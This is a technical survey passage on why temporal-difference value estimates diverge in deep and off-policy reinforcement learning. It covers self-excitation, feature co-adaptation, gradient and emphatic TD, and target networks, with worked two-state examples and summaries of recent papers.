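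Training a neural network at one point can change its estimate at a distant point more than at the point itself. With most kernels, the influence of one point on another fades with distance. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, behave differently because they become nearly linear far from the origin, and their sensitivity to the weights grows with the size of the input. In a two-layer example with two inputs, raising the estimate at (0.1, 0.2) raised the estimate at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. If (4, 4) supplied the target for (0.1, 0.2) and γ were 0.99, an update that raised the prediction by 1 would raise the target by nearly 4.5. The effect is strong at the edge of the allowed action range, where the highest-rated actions tend to drift. Layer normalisation largely removes the effect.

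In experiments on standard offline datasets for simulated robots, a higher γ gave a higher SEEM, as the formula implies. The runs with a clearly positive SEEM were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million. Within single runs, the estimates stayed steady until SEEM rose, and then they grew rapidly.

Divergence was worse with less data. When Yue and colleagues kept only a random 1% of the transitions, values diverged in every offline algorithm they tried, including ones designed to avoid overestimation. In a complete log, the state whose value is used to compute one target is usually the starting state of the next transition, so its value is updated too. Random deletion removes many of these next transitions, much as dropping s₃ did in the three-cell column.

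### How fast the estimates grow

If A never changed, the TD errors would grow by a constant factor per update. In a ReLU network they can grow faster. Doubling every weight in a network with L layers multiplies the output by 2ᴸ, ignoring the bias terms, and each gradient by 2ᴸ⁻¹. The kernel is a product of two gradients, so it grows by 2²ᴸ⁻². Larger estimates thus come with a larger kernel, which makes the estimates grow faster still. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step is proportional to the gradient, Yue and colleagues derive

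‖u‖ ∝ 1 / (1 − ct)^(L/(2L − 2))

for some positive constant c. This becomes infinite at t = 1/c, after a finite number of updates. With two layers the exponent is 1, so 1/‖u‖ falls in a straight line and the point where the line reaches zero is the moment of collapse.

In a real training run, a line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605. According to the fitted line, ‖u‖ rose only from about 4.5 to about 6.7 over those fifty steps. When training continued, the network's outputs and parameters became undefined at the predicted step. This is one run with a simple optimiser, but the prediction is much more precise than those most theories of deep learning offer.

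Most practitioners use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so bigger gradients don't produce bigger steps. If the gradients keep pointing the same way, each parameter moves by about the learning rate η per update. The weights then grow in proportion to the number of updates t, and the estimates of an L-layer network grow as tᴸ. Yue and colleagues found that estimates from three-layer networks grew roughly as t³.

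This matters for the Atari results because those runs also used Adam. Their networks had four layers, and each run lasted about 1.25 million updates. If the same law holds for convolutional networks, a case Yue and colleagues leave to future work, unchecked growth would multiply the value estimates by about 2 × 10¹² between the thousandth update and the last. The usual 32-bit floating-point numbers overflow only near 10³⁸, so the absence of overflow in 2018 is weak evidence that the growth had stopped. The runs whose estimates fell from over a million to below 100 are better evidence.

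### What the theorem assumes

The result requires very small steps. The highest-rated actions must also stop changing during training, as must the direction of the kernel, meaning the relative sizes of its entries (the overall scale may still grow). Yue and colleagues saw both happen in all the tasks they checked, with networks of ordinary width, but say they do not know why.

The recovering two-state example violates the assumption about the kernel, because the growth changes the relative sizes of the kernel's entries until the feedback stops. A positive SEEM early in training therefore means that errors are growing at that moment. The theorem implies that the growth will continue only if the kernel keeps its direction.

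New data can also change that direction, so the theorem does not cover online learning. It does not cover target networks either. DQN uses both, so the theorem cannot explain why DQN works.

The effect of a target network can be worked out for one transition and a constant kernel. Suppose the delayed copy stays frozen until the current network matches its target exactly. The target stays fixed during this time, so the TD error shrinks to 0. But training also changes the estimate at x′, by k(x′, x)/k(x, x) times the change at x. When the network is next copied, the target changes too, and the new TD error is γk(x′, x)/k(x, x) times the error after the previous copy. This factor exceeds 1 under the same condition as before. If training used only state 1 of the two-state example, each copy would multiply the error by 2γ, or 1.98.

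St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extend the kernel analysis to frozen targets and changing batches of data. They assume an infinitely wide network, whose kernel stays constant, and derive a formula for the network's estimates at any moment in training. In a small grid world with a key and a locked door, the training loss jumped whenever new data came in and then fell back to nearly 0. They had to restart the schedule of shrinking step sizes with each new batch to keep training from collapsing. A loss near 0 means the network fits its current targets, which may still be far from the true values. Assuming a constant kernel also rules out both the accelerating growth under SGD and the kind of recovery that the extra parameter produced.

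### The same feedback in an earlier analysis

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, had described much of this feedback before Yue and colleagues. They wrote the average update of all the values, to a first approximation, as

Q ← Q + ηKD(BQ − Q)

Here K is the matrix of kernel values, D contains the share of updates that each state-action pair receives, and BQ is the set of Bellman targets. In terms of the triad, K represents function approximation, D represents off-policy data and BQ represents bootstrapping. If a pair is missing from the data, its entry in D is 0. Its value then changes only when updates to other pairs affect it through K, and is never corrected using its own TD error.

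Achiam and colleagues also proved a condition under which this update is a contraction when K stays fixed. Every pair must appear in the data. For each pair, the combined spillover from all other pairs, weighted by their shares of the data, must be at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of the pair's own weighted kernel value, or 1/199 at γ = 0.99. They call the condition extremely restrictive, and no practical network is likely to meet it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still learn without trouble, as DQN often does.

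Their description of how failures combine has held up better. Suppose generalisation slightly raises the values of state-action pairs missing from the data. Those values enter the targets of the pairs that lead to them, so training raises the values of those pairs too, and generalisation then raises the values of the missing pairs again. If the network generalised little, the values of the missing pairs would be wrong but would stay near their starting points instead of continuing to grow.

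To test this, Achiam and colleagues built an algorithm that rescales the TD errors in each batch to cancel the spillover within it. The algorithm trained simulated robots stably without target networks, but it required a lot of computation. This result supports their view that spillover matters, although cancelling it within a batch does not directly address spillover onto state-action pairs outside the data.

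### Feature co-adaptation

Offline training can also go wrong while the average value estimate is stable. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) trained value networks on 1% of DQN's replay data from two Atari games. They measured the dot product φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′) between the features of consecutive state-action pairs, where the features are the outputs of the last hidden layer. With Q-learning, this dot product kept rising even after the average estimate had levelled off. They call this feature co-adaptation.

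Offline Sarsa, which takes the next action from the log, kept the dot products low, as did plain regression on observed returns. The dot products did not stay low under TD learning with next actions freshly sampled from the behaviour policy, although this method aims at the same values as offline Sarsa. Bootstrapping alone therefore does not explain the high dot products. The sampled actions were typical of the behaviour policy, but many did not occur in the dataset at the state where they were sampled, so the network never trained on them directly.

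Their explanation starts from the noise in gradient descent. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and noisy updates drift among these solutions. In supervised learning they drift toward solutions with small gradients, which tend to generalise well. For TD learning, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Kumar and colleagues find a drift toward low values of

R = Σ [ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′) ]

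R falls when the gradients at consecutive pairs align. If every next pair also occurs in the data as a current pair, the squared term keeps R from falling below (1 − γ) times the sum of the squared gradients. But if a next pair never occurs as a current pair, its gradient can grow without increasing the squared term.

This account and self-excitation are related, despite the disagreements between their proponents. The quantity in the brackets is k(x, x) − γk(x′, x), so R is the sum of the diagonal entries of A with the sign reversed. Since a matrix's diagonal sum equals the sum of its eigenvalues, a negative R means that at least one eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, and the TD errors start to amplify themselves. Kumar and colleagues prove a version of this for linear features, in which TD does not converge if the summed dot products of consecutive features reach 1/γ times the summed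 squares of the current ones. In the two-state example with equal sampling, the dot products add up to 2 + 4 = 6 and the squares to 1 + 4 = 5, so the condition is γ ≥ 5/6, which matches the threshold at which w stops converging.

The experiments only partly support the account. When training started from a well-trained network with small dot products, DQN and conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method that lowers the values of unseen actions, got worse almost immediately as the dot products rose. The training loss stayed small, so poor fit did not cause the decline. On 17 Atari games with 5% of the data, adding a penalty on the dot products raised CQL's normalised score, averaged over training, from 78 to 106, and that of REM, an ensemble method, from 26 to 60. On one robot maze, CQL scored 24 after two million updates without the penalty and 73 with it. Performance on Atari still declined from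 its peak in long runs.

Yue and colleagues object that the derivation assumes a training loss close to 0, which they say is mostly untrue in practice. They also tried the penalty on a different offline algorithm in the mazes and, after searching over penalty strengths, found no substantial gain in stability or score. The most plausible explanation is that the two groups were looking at different stages or kinds of failure. A slow drift among solutions that fit the data can degrade a network that would otherwise be stable, but fast divergence may start for another reason.

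*Less is More* (2026) develops the idea of a harmful interaction between the gradients at the current and next states. It splits the variance of the TD error into a part resembling ordinary supervised noise and a cross term that depends on how these two gradients vary together. The paper proposes grouping transitions with similar gradient pairs and drawing each batch from a single group, which keeps unrelated transitions from interfering with each other. It also adds a penalty to offset what remains of the cross term.

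### Tests from 2026

Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO* (this is a different Yue), extend the eigenvalue test to Adam. Adam moves the parameters along a running average of past gradients, so the next TD error depends on the last two. For one transition,

uₜ₊₁ = [1 + β + η(1 − β)S] uₜ − βuₜ₋₁

where β sets how slowly the average forgets and S plays the part of A. Whenever S is positive, one solution of this recurrence grows, whatever β is, so averaging past gradients cannot rescue a transition that excites itself. The bigger difference lies in S, since Adam's separate scaling of each parameter changes the kernel. The same network and data could in principle be stable under SGD and unstable under Adam, or the reverse.

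The derivation treats that scaling as fixed and therefore implies growth by a constant factor. It can describe the onset of divergence, but the growing gradients later change the scaling, and the polynomial law then describes the growth better. Qiao and colleagues compare their criterion with two offline training runs, one stable and one that collapsed, and it matches both. However, they tested only two runs and measured the eigenvalue late in training, where the fixed-scaling approximation is most accurate, so the result supports using the criterion to diagnose divergence more than to predict it.

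Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found runaway values even with expert data. Each agent in a team has its own value estimate, and a mixing network combines these into one value for the team. On one task, the team value grew exponentially when the mixing network was nonlinear, but stayed bounded when the team value was a simple sum or the agents had separate critics. All three setups used the same demonstrations, so the form of the function approximator must have made the difference. Lee and colleagues attribute the growth to the mixer's sensitivity. If a change in the agents' values changes the team value by more than 1/γ times as much, an error grows when it passes through the target. This criterion is rough, because a matrix can have a large norm without an eigenvalue that makes errors grow.

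Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, training 612 actor-critic agents online on simulated robots. They stress-tested the agents with critics 2,048 units wide and up to 16 updates per environment step. They stopped a run early if the critic's loss passed 10⁸ or its average estimate passed a million. On a walking task with four updates per step, 31 of 64 runs passed one of these limits within 80,000 steps, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

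If the estimates grew by a constant factor, their logarithm would follow a straight line over time, while polynomial growth would bend it downward. Bu and colleagues found this downward bend in all 72 terminated runs they checked for it. On the walking task, extending the early straight line predicted the end of the run a median of 32,000 steps too early. These results count against constant-factor growth and are compatible with the polynomial law, though many other curves also bend downward. The early growth rate, measured by step 15,000, still ranked 78% of comparable pairs of runs correctly on the walking task and 98% on a four-legged robot.

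Bu and colleagues also distinguished growing value estimates from degraded features. On one task, more than three quarters of the units in the critic's last hidden layer became inactive, yet the estimates stayed in the hundreds and the agent kept improving. In 24 closely logged runs, the estimates began to grow rapidly first. In 14 of these runs, the features then lost diversity, typically about 500 steps later. Degraded features are therefore neither sufficient for divergence nor an obvious first step toward it. These results do not directly test co-adaptation, because a critic can have many inactive units without large dot products between consecutive features.

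The results on network size agree with those from Atari. With 16 updates per step on the walking task, all ten runs with wide networks hit a limit within 30,000 steps, while none of the 24 runs with 256-unit networks did so within 40,000. The smaller networks also trained on smaller batches, so width may not fully explain the difference.

It is harder to say whether growing values are beyond recovery, as the title says. Bu and colleagues stopped any run that hit a limit, so their experiments could not have shown a later fall like those in the Atari runs. But of the 33 runs on the walking task that never hit a limit, 30 still had rising estimates when training ended.

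## Algorithms built to converge

An agent that chooses its own actions can change the data it collects to keep its estimates bounded. With a fixed log, researchers can change only the update rule. Since 1995 they have designed several rules that are stable with linear features and off-policy data, at least on average and with small enough step sizes.

### An update without an objective

TD is not gradient descent, because its average update, b − Aw, is usually not the gradient of any function. In a gradient, raising the first weight must change the second component by as much as raising the second weight changes the first. The two-state example fails this test when a table replaces the shared weight. Raising V(2) changes the update to V(1), whose target contains V(2), but raising V(1) has no effect on the update to V(2), so no function has this update as its gradient. Settai (2026), in *On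 the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, calls such an update a non-conservative vector field and points out that it can diverge or oscillate even without sampling noise.

Tabular TD converges even though it has no objective to descend. Having an objective doesn't guarantee convergence either. With a single weight, TD always descends some objective, but in the original two-state example, with γ = 0.99 and equal sampling, that objective is −0.235w², which has no minimum.

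Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain why on-policy TD manages without an objective. Let e(s) be the difference between the current estimate and the one TD converges to, and consider

f = (1 − γ) × average of e(s)² + γ × ½ × average of [e(s) − e(s′)]²

A TD step makes the same progress along the straight line to the minimum of f as half a gradient descent step, even though TD does not follow the gradient of f. Proofs about gradient descent therefore apply to TD almost unchanged. This equality requires s and s′ to have the same distribution, and off-policy data violate this condition.

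### Residual gradients

Leemon Baird's 1995 paper, the source of the star, also proposed a remedy. Write δ for the TD error. The Bellman error of a state is the average of δ over the possible next states, and it is zero everywhere only for the true value function. Baird's residual-gradient method descends the mean squared Bellman error, and so keeps the part of the derivative that TD drops:

w ← w + η δ [∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)]

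In the two-state example, an update now changes w in proportion to −(2γ − 1)²w at state 1 and −4(1 − γ)²w at state 2. Neither change points away from zero, so no mixture of the two states can make w diverge. The method also applies to neural networks.

Learning is slower, however. At γ = 0.99, the pull at state 2 is −0.0004w, a hundredth of TD's. The factor (1 − γ)² appears because an estimate that bootstraps from itself can be far off even when its TD error is tiny.

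A less obvious problem arises when transitions are random. Sutton and Barto give an example in which state A leads to B or C with equal probability. B then ends the episode with a reward of 1, C ends it with 0, and γ = 1. The true values are ½, 1 and 0. With these values, the TD error on leaving A is +½ or −½. Its average is zero, as it should be, but its average square is ¼. The update above reduces the average square by pulling the values of B and C together. When the values are stored in a table, it settles on ¾ for B and ¼ for C, even though B is always followed by a reward of 1.

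The correct gradient multiplies an average TD error by an average gradient. Estimating this product requires two independent next states from the same state s, which is known as the double-sampling problem. A simulator that can return to an earlier state can supply the second sample, and in a deterministic environment no second sample is needed. A log of a random environment usually lacks the second sample because it rarely contains the same state twice.

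### Small Bellman errors, large value errors

Minimising the Bellman error may be a poor goal even for a program that could compute it exactly, because a value function with a smaller Bellman error can be much less accurate. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every estimate is too high by 50. The target is then too high by 49.5, so the Bellman error is only −0.5. If the estimates are instead off by 1, alternating between too high and too low from one state to the next, the Bellman error is 1.99 in size, about four times as large.

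The two quantities are related by

true value − estimate = the expected sum of γᵗ × (Bellman error at step t)

Small Bellman errors of the same sign accumulate along a trajectory, and large ones of opposite signs cancel. The only general guarantee is that the largest value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest Bellman error, and the first example reaches that limit.

Scott Fujimoto and colleagues made this argument in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) and added that finite data weaken the link further. For example, a log might contain one transition, from s to s′, with a reward of 0 and no record of what happens after s′. The estimates 99 for s and 100 for s′ have zero Bellman error on this log, as do 0 and 0 and infinitely many other pairs. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) gives an example from a classic problem about when to replace an engine,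 where the Bellman error is zero but the value error is large. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence of accurate values, even for an algorithm that is certain to minimise that loss.

### Gradient TD

Gradient TD methods keep the idea of a true objective but choose one that the program can estimate from single transitions. TD with linear features comes to rest where b − Aw = 0. This vector is the average of δφ(s), so at rest the TD errors have no remaining correlation with any feature. *Revisiting a Design Choice in Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) starts from the most direct objective, the squared length of this vector. Descending it gives, apart from a constant factor,

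w ← w + η Aᵀ(b − Aw)

Convergence now depends on AᵀA instead of A. TD diverges when A has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, but AᵀA has only positive eigenvalues for any invertible A, so small enough steps converge.

Aᵀ and b − Aw are both averages, so their product is again a product of averages, but here any two independent transitions can be used to estimate it, even if they start from different states. GTD, the first of these algorithms, instead kept a running estimate of b − Aw, which has only one entry per feature.

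Its successors, GTD2 and TDC, which Richard Sutton, Hamid Maei and colleagues published in 2009, measure the error in more natural units. The Bellman errors of all states form a function of the state, which the features usually cannot represent. Replace it with the nearest function they can represent, and take the mean square of that. The result is the projected Bellman error. With C = Σ d(s)φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, it equals

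PBE(w) = (b − Aw)ᵀ C⁻¹ (b − Aw)

The vector h = C⁻¹(b − Aw) is the second set of weights. It is the solution of an ordinary regression that predicts the TD error from the features, so h · φ(s) estimates the average TD error in state s. The program learns it alongside w, with its own step size β:

h ← h + β [δ − h · φ(s)] φ(s)

Half the downhill gradient of the PBE is Aᵀh, which is the average of [φ(s) − γφ(s′)](h · φ(s)). GTD2 follows a sample of it:

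w ← w + η (h · φ(s)) [φ(s) − γφ(s′)]

Compared with the residual gradient, the only change is that the learned prediction h · φ(s) has replaced the TD error δ. Since h already averages over many transitions, one next state is enough. TDC rearranges the same gradient:

w ← w + η [δφ(s) − γ(h · φ(s)) φ(s′)]

The first term is the TD update. *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (2021) describes the second as a correction that makes the TD update follow the direction of the gradient. When the target policy differs from the behaviour policy, the sampled updates also include the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities.

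In the two-state example with γ = 0.99 and equal sampling, C is 2.5 and b − Aw is 0.47w, so h settles at 0.188w. Adding the correction of −0.558w to TD's average change of +0.47w gives −0.088w. With a step size of 0.1, w shrinks by 0.9% per update, whereas TD would increase it by 4.7%.

These figures assume that h has converged for the current w. The usual proofs ensure this by making w update ever more slowly relative to h. *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion* (2025) describes TDC with a step-size ratio, η/β, that tends to 0. In practice, users have to choose both step sizes, and a pair that works well on one problem may work badly on another.

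Gradient TD is also slow where TD is close to unstable, because its speed depends on the square of A. In Baird's star, the features can represent any value function, so the projected Bellman error equals the Bellman error, and TDC corrects errors as weakly as the residual gradient does. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023) calculates that, with γ = 0.9 and a near-optimal step size of 0.005, each update at the centre of the star multiplies the error by 0.99975, so halving it takes about 2,800 updates. At γ = 0.99, the same step size would need about 280,000. The flat learning curves in earlier papers were the result of slow convergence, not convergence to a wrong answer.

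### Emphatic TD

Emphatic TD changes how much each update counts, but not its direction. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) derives the weights from a sufficient condition for stability. In plain terms, the condition is that each state's update weight must be at least γ times the weight flowing into it from the states that bootstrap on it.

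With on-policy data, the inflow to a state equals the state's own share of the data, so the condition always holds. In the two-state example with equal sampling, state 2 has a weight of ½. Both states bootstrap on it, so the inflow is 1, and the condition requires a weight of 0.99.

The remedy is to define the weight f(s) as the state's share of the data plus γ times the inflow. State 1 has no inflow under the target policy, so its weight stays at ½. State 2's weight satisfies f(2) = ½ + 0.99 × (½ + f(2)), which gives f(2) = 99.5. With these weights, the average TD update changes from +0.47w to −3.49w. On Baird's star, the centre gets nearly 700 times the weight of each outer state. An earlier proposal by Precup, Sutton and Dasgupta reweighted the data to match the target policy's long-run distribution, but its variance was so high that they eventually abandoned it. The emphatic weights are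 a more limited correction, based on where the target policy would go if it started from states in the data and stopped with probability 1 − γ at each step.

The program does not need to know f. It keeps a single number, the follow-on trace F, and multiplies each update by it:

Fₜ = 1 + γρₜ₋₁Fₜ₋₁

w ← w + η Fₜ ρₜ δₜ φ(sₜ)

where ρ is the ratio of the action's probabilities under the target and behaviour policies. A user who cares more about some states can replace the 1 with a different number for each state, which Sutton and colleagues call the interest. There is only one set of weights and one step size, a real advantage over gradient TD.

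The problem is that the trace F multiplies the ratios ρ together. On Baird's star, ρ is 7 whenever the behaviour policy selects the move to the centre, and three such moves in a row raise F from 1 to 389. Longer runs are rarer, and the average of F is only 100. But each additional move multiplies F² by more than it divides the run's probability, so the variance of F is infinite.

### Stable on average, unstable in practice

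Emphatic TD is stable in the sense that its average update contracts, but the sampled updates can still diverge at a constant step size.

The two-state example is enough to show it. As before, let the behaviour policy choose by coin flip between the move to state 2, which the target policy always takes, and a return to state 1, which it never takes. With γ = 0.99, every return resets F to 1, and every other move replaces F with 1 + 1.98F. The sampled updates are

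at state 1: w ← (1 + 1.96η) w

at state 2: w ← (1 − 0.08ηF) w

and a return leaves w unchanged.

With η = 0.1, w grows by about 1.5% per step in the long run, even though the average update multiplies it by 0.65. Successive multipliers compound, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of their magnitudes, which here is about +0.015 per step. The average update shrinks w only because of rare, very large values of F, and these values make individual updates overshoot. For example, after ten moves in a row to state 2, F is 1,870 and the next such move multiplies w by about −14.

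With a step size below about 0.001, w shrinks. At 0.01, it still grows by about 0.13% per step. At 0.0001, it takes about 53,000 steps to halve, compared with the 2,000 steps predicted from the average update.

This is consistent with the convergence theorems in *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) and *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025), which both use step sizes that shrink over time. Liu, Chen and Zhang prove that the weights stay bounded in a wide class of algorithms, including off-policy ones whose traces have infinite variance. They stress that only the average matrix needs to behave well, since the individual sampled matrices have no special property. Shrinking steps eventually fall below any threshold like the one at 0.001, but w may have grown enormously by then.

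For constant step sizes, *Weak Convergence Properties of Constrained Emphatic Temporal-difference Learning* (2015) shows that if the weights are kept inside a bounded region, their running averages concentrate around the solution as the step size goes to zero. Because this result describes a limit, it does not guarantee the same behavior at the step size used in practice. Ordinary TD has a milder form of this difficulty. According to *Self-Normalized Inference for Constant-Stepsize Temporal-Difference Learning under Markovian Sampling* (2026), an analysis at a fixed step size has to account for the noise that multiplies the weights, which becomes negligible only when the steps shrink.

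A more promising fix is to replace the trace with its average in each state. In the example, that average is 1 at state 1 and 199 at state 2. The average update is the same as before, but with η = 0.1 the sampled w now shrinks by about 8% per step. The averages have to be learned. They satisfy an equation much like the Bellman equation, except that it runs backwards, from each state to its predecessors. White, van Hasselt and their co-authors (2021) learn them with a time-reversed form of TD. The learned weights also work with transitions drawn at random from a replay buffer, whereas a follow-on trace needs whole trajectories in order. However, this method requires a second learned function, and an error in it distorts the weights on which stability depends.

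### Why deep networks rarely use them

*Gradient Iterated Temporal-difference Learning* (Vincent, Gerhardt and Tripathi, 2026) observes that gradient TD has seen little use and suggests slow learning as a possible reason. The examples above make that plausible. Plain TD is faster when it is stable, and it is often stable with a target network and enough care.

The convergence guarantees are also easy to lose. *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction* (2026) tested several of these methods at seven step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1, with 30 random seeds each. Two of them, GTD2-MP (a variant of GTD2) and STHTD-MP (the paper's own proposal), are gradient methods that take a trial step, compute the gradient there and apply it from the starting point. On the two-state example, STHTD-MP's error fell to about 2 × 10⁻²¹ at the largest step size, about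 nine orders of magnitude below GTD2-MP's.

On Baird's star, however, the new method and GTD2-MP both reached their lowest error, near 1.94, at a step size of about 0.01. At 0.1, the new method diverged in 23 of the 30 runs and GTD2-MP in 15. Emphatic TD did worse as the step size grew and diverged, as expected from its infinite variance. A method with a convergence proof can therefore outperform others by nine orders of magnitude on one toy problem and diverge on another. Someone training a large network cannot check every step size in this way.

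Then there is the restriction to linear features. The projection behind the PBE finds the nearest function in a fixed flat space, but a neural network's features change during training, so there is no fixed space to project onto. Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the objective to nonlinear functions. The idea that makes this possible fits on one line. For any number x,

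x² = max over y of (2xy − y²)

and the maximum is at y = x. Let x be the Bellman error of a state and y the output h(s) of a second function. The squared Bellman error then becomes the largest achievable average of 2δh(s) − h(s)². This expression contains δ only once for each transition, so the double-sampling problem disappears.

The expression measures the full Bellman error if h can be any function of the state, and exactly the PBE if h has to be linear in the same features as V. A neural network for h gives something in between. The algorithm trains h to increase the expression and V to decrease it. With neural networks on four control problems, it was more stable across runs and less sensitive to its settings than the alternatives. This is encouraging, though four problems is a small test compared with the 57 Atari games of 2018.

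*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Esraa Elelimy and colleagues, 2025) extended this objective to multi-step returns. Multi-step returns address part of the speed problem, because one-step methods pass information back slowly, as the column example showed. The resulting algorithms outperformed PPO, a widely used method that learns a policy from fresh data, on simulated robots. They also outperformed StreamQ, a form of Q-learning without a replay buffer, on simplified Atari games.

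Vincent and colleagues try to speed up learning in a different way, by building on iterated TD learning. This method trains a chain of value functions at once, each toward the Bellman targets computed from the previous one. The chain learns several Bellman updates in parallel, but every function's target changes during training, and the semi-gradient doesn't account for that change. Their algorithm combines the chain with gradient TD to make it more stable.

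Researchers have also made some progress on guarantees for TD's own update. Settai proves exponential convergence for a form of off-policy Q-learning with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. The proof covers networks in the mean-field limit, an idealisation with infinitely many units in which the features can still change during training. Earlier results for nonlinear TD allowed for learned features or established convergence of the final weights, but not both. It is not yet known how much of this result holds for networks of ordinary width.

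### Convergence to what?

The methods built to converge can also settle on bad answers, as the earlier two-state example with rewards of −3.9 and 1 shows rather brutally. TD diverges there once more than a third of the updates fall on state 1, but the other methods still have well-defined solutions:

| Method | Estimates with 33.5% of updates at state 1 | Estimates with 50% at state 1 |
|---|---|---|
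| TD | diverges | diverges |
| Gradient TD | −11.75 and −23.5 | 4.75 and 9.5 |
| Residual gradient | 4.89 and 9.78 | 4.88 and 9.76 |
| Emphatic TD | 5.01 and 10.02 | 5.01 and 10.03 |
| True values | 5.1 and 10 | 5.1 and 10 |

With equal sampling, gradient TD works in a case where TD fails. Near the boundary, however, it is guaranteed to converge to values of the wrong sign, where the projected Bellman error is exactly zero. At a step size of 0.1, covering most of the distance to that solution would take about 7.5 million updates, so a user might never discover the problem. Gradient TD has the same fixed point as TD, b/A, and changes only whether the weights reach it. It can therefore converge to every bad fixed point that TD converges to, as well as to bad ones from which TD would diverge.

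Residual gradients do well here because the transitions are deterministic and the features are nearly perfect. With random transitions they need the second sample, and with poor features a bad value function may have the smallest Bellman error. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) gives these two problems as the reason the field moved to the projected error.

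Emphatic TD has the best claim to a good solution. When distance is weighted by emphasis, the Bellman operator multiplies the distance between two value functions by at most √γ, so the on-policy argument applies again. The emphasis-weighted mean squared error at the solution is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest the features allow, the same factor as for on-policy TD. However, value estimates can still be far off in states with little emphasis. The bound also applies only to the solution of the average update, which the weights learned from samples may never reach.

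Other work changes the weighting to get a better solution. He, Che and colleagues alter the follow-on trace over time to try to recover the on-policy solution with lower variance than full reweighting (*Loosely Consistent Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning*). Sowmya (2026) estimates the relevant distribution from the data and bounds the error by a multiple of the best achievable error (*Mitigating Steady-State Bias in Off-Policy TD Learning via Distributional Correction*). The multiple depends on how good that estimate is, so the difficulty shifts from estimating the values to estimating the distribution.

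All the methods that use action ratios also assume that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) states this assumption in its summary of emphatic TD. If the behaviour policy has no chance of taking an action, the ratio for that action has zero in the denominator, and the log contains no transition to reweight.

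## Target networks, normalisation and other stabilisers

Most deep reinforcement learning programs keep the plain TD update and stabilise it with additions: a delayed copy of the network, a penalty on large weights, or layers that rescale the network's activations. These additions add little computation and often work well, but none prevents every kind of divergence.

### Target networks

DQN copies the current weights into its target network only periodically, while many actor-critic methods move their target weights a small fraction of the way toward the current weights after every update. Both approaches keep the targets nearly fixed for a while, so training is close to ordinary regression.

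In the two-state example, let w̄ be the frozen copy of w. Both targets are then 2γw̄. Fitting the two states equally means minimising

(2γw̄ − w)² + (2γw̄ − 2w)²

The minimum is at w = (6γ/5)w̄, as in the complete refit described earlier, so w still diverges for γ above 5/6, but more slowly. At γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, a hundred ordinary TD updates multiply w by about 99, while a hundred updates toward a frozen copy multiply it by 1.19.

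On Baird's star, where complete refitting converges, a target network can stop the divergence. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) tested this in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01. The weights diverged when the program copied them to the target network after every 1, 5 or 10 updates, and converged when it made 500 or more updates per copy. A calculation using the average update gives a threshold of about 77 updates per copy.

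Copying the network less often than necessary slows learning. By the same calculation, the error on the star halves about every 3,400 updates with 100 updates between copies, but only about every 30,000 with 500. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between stability and recency. Its algorithm emphasises transitions on which the current network and the copy largely agree. It improved peak scores on a ten-game Atari benchmark by a median of 38%, and training took less than 4% longer.

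Fellows and colleagues also explain when a target network can help. If the step sizes shrink to zero, the target network does not affect stability, however many updates the program makes per copy. They prove that learning with a constant step size converges to a small region around a solution, even for nonlinear functions and off-policy data. The proof requires that complete refitting would be a contraction, that the regression between copies is well behaved, and that there are enough updates per copy. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) has a similar result for linear Q-learning. Under conditions on the matrices involved, a long enough copying period or slow enough averaging gives exact convergence to the projected Bellman solution.

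The two-state example fails the contraction condition. Fellows and colleagues propose to meet it with an added term that leaves the TD solution where it is, and they argue that suitable settings always exist. But with a single weight their term changes the multiplier per copy to

1 + (6γ − 5)/D

where D is 5 in the plain regression and some other number once the term is present. The gradient steps between copies converge only if D is positive, and then the multiplier is above 1 whenever γ exceeds 5/6. So this proposal cannot rescue the two-state example, and the claim that it breaks the deadly triad in general is too strong. Kang reaches a similar verdict for linear functions: a target network smooths the path to the projected solution, but it cannot move that solution or turn an expanding refit into a contraction.

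### Penalties on the weights

A more direct remedy is to penalise large weights. Adding λw² to the summed squared error above, which statisticians call ridge regularisation, changes the update per copy to

w ← 6γ/(5 + λ) × w̄

This shrinks w once λ exceeds 6γ − 5, which is 0.94 at γ = 0.99. The same penalty would stabilise plain TD on this example at the same threshold, so the target network does not improve stability here.

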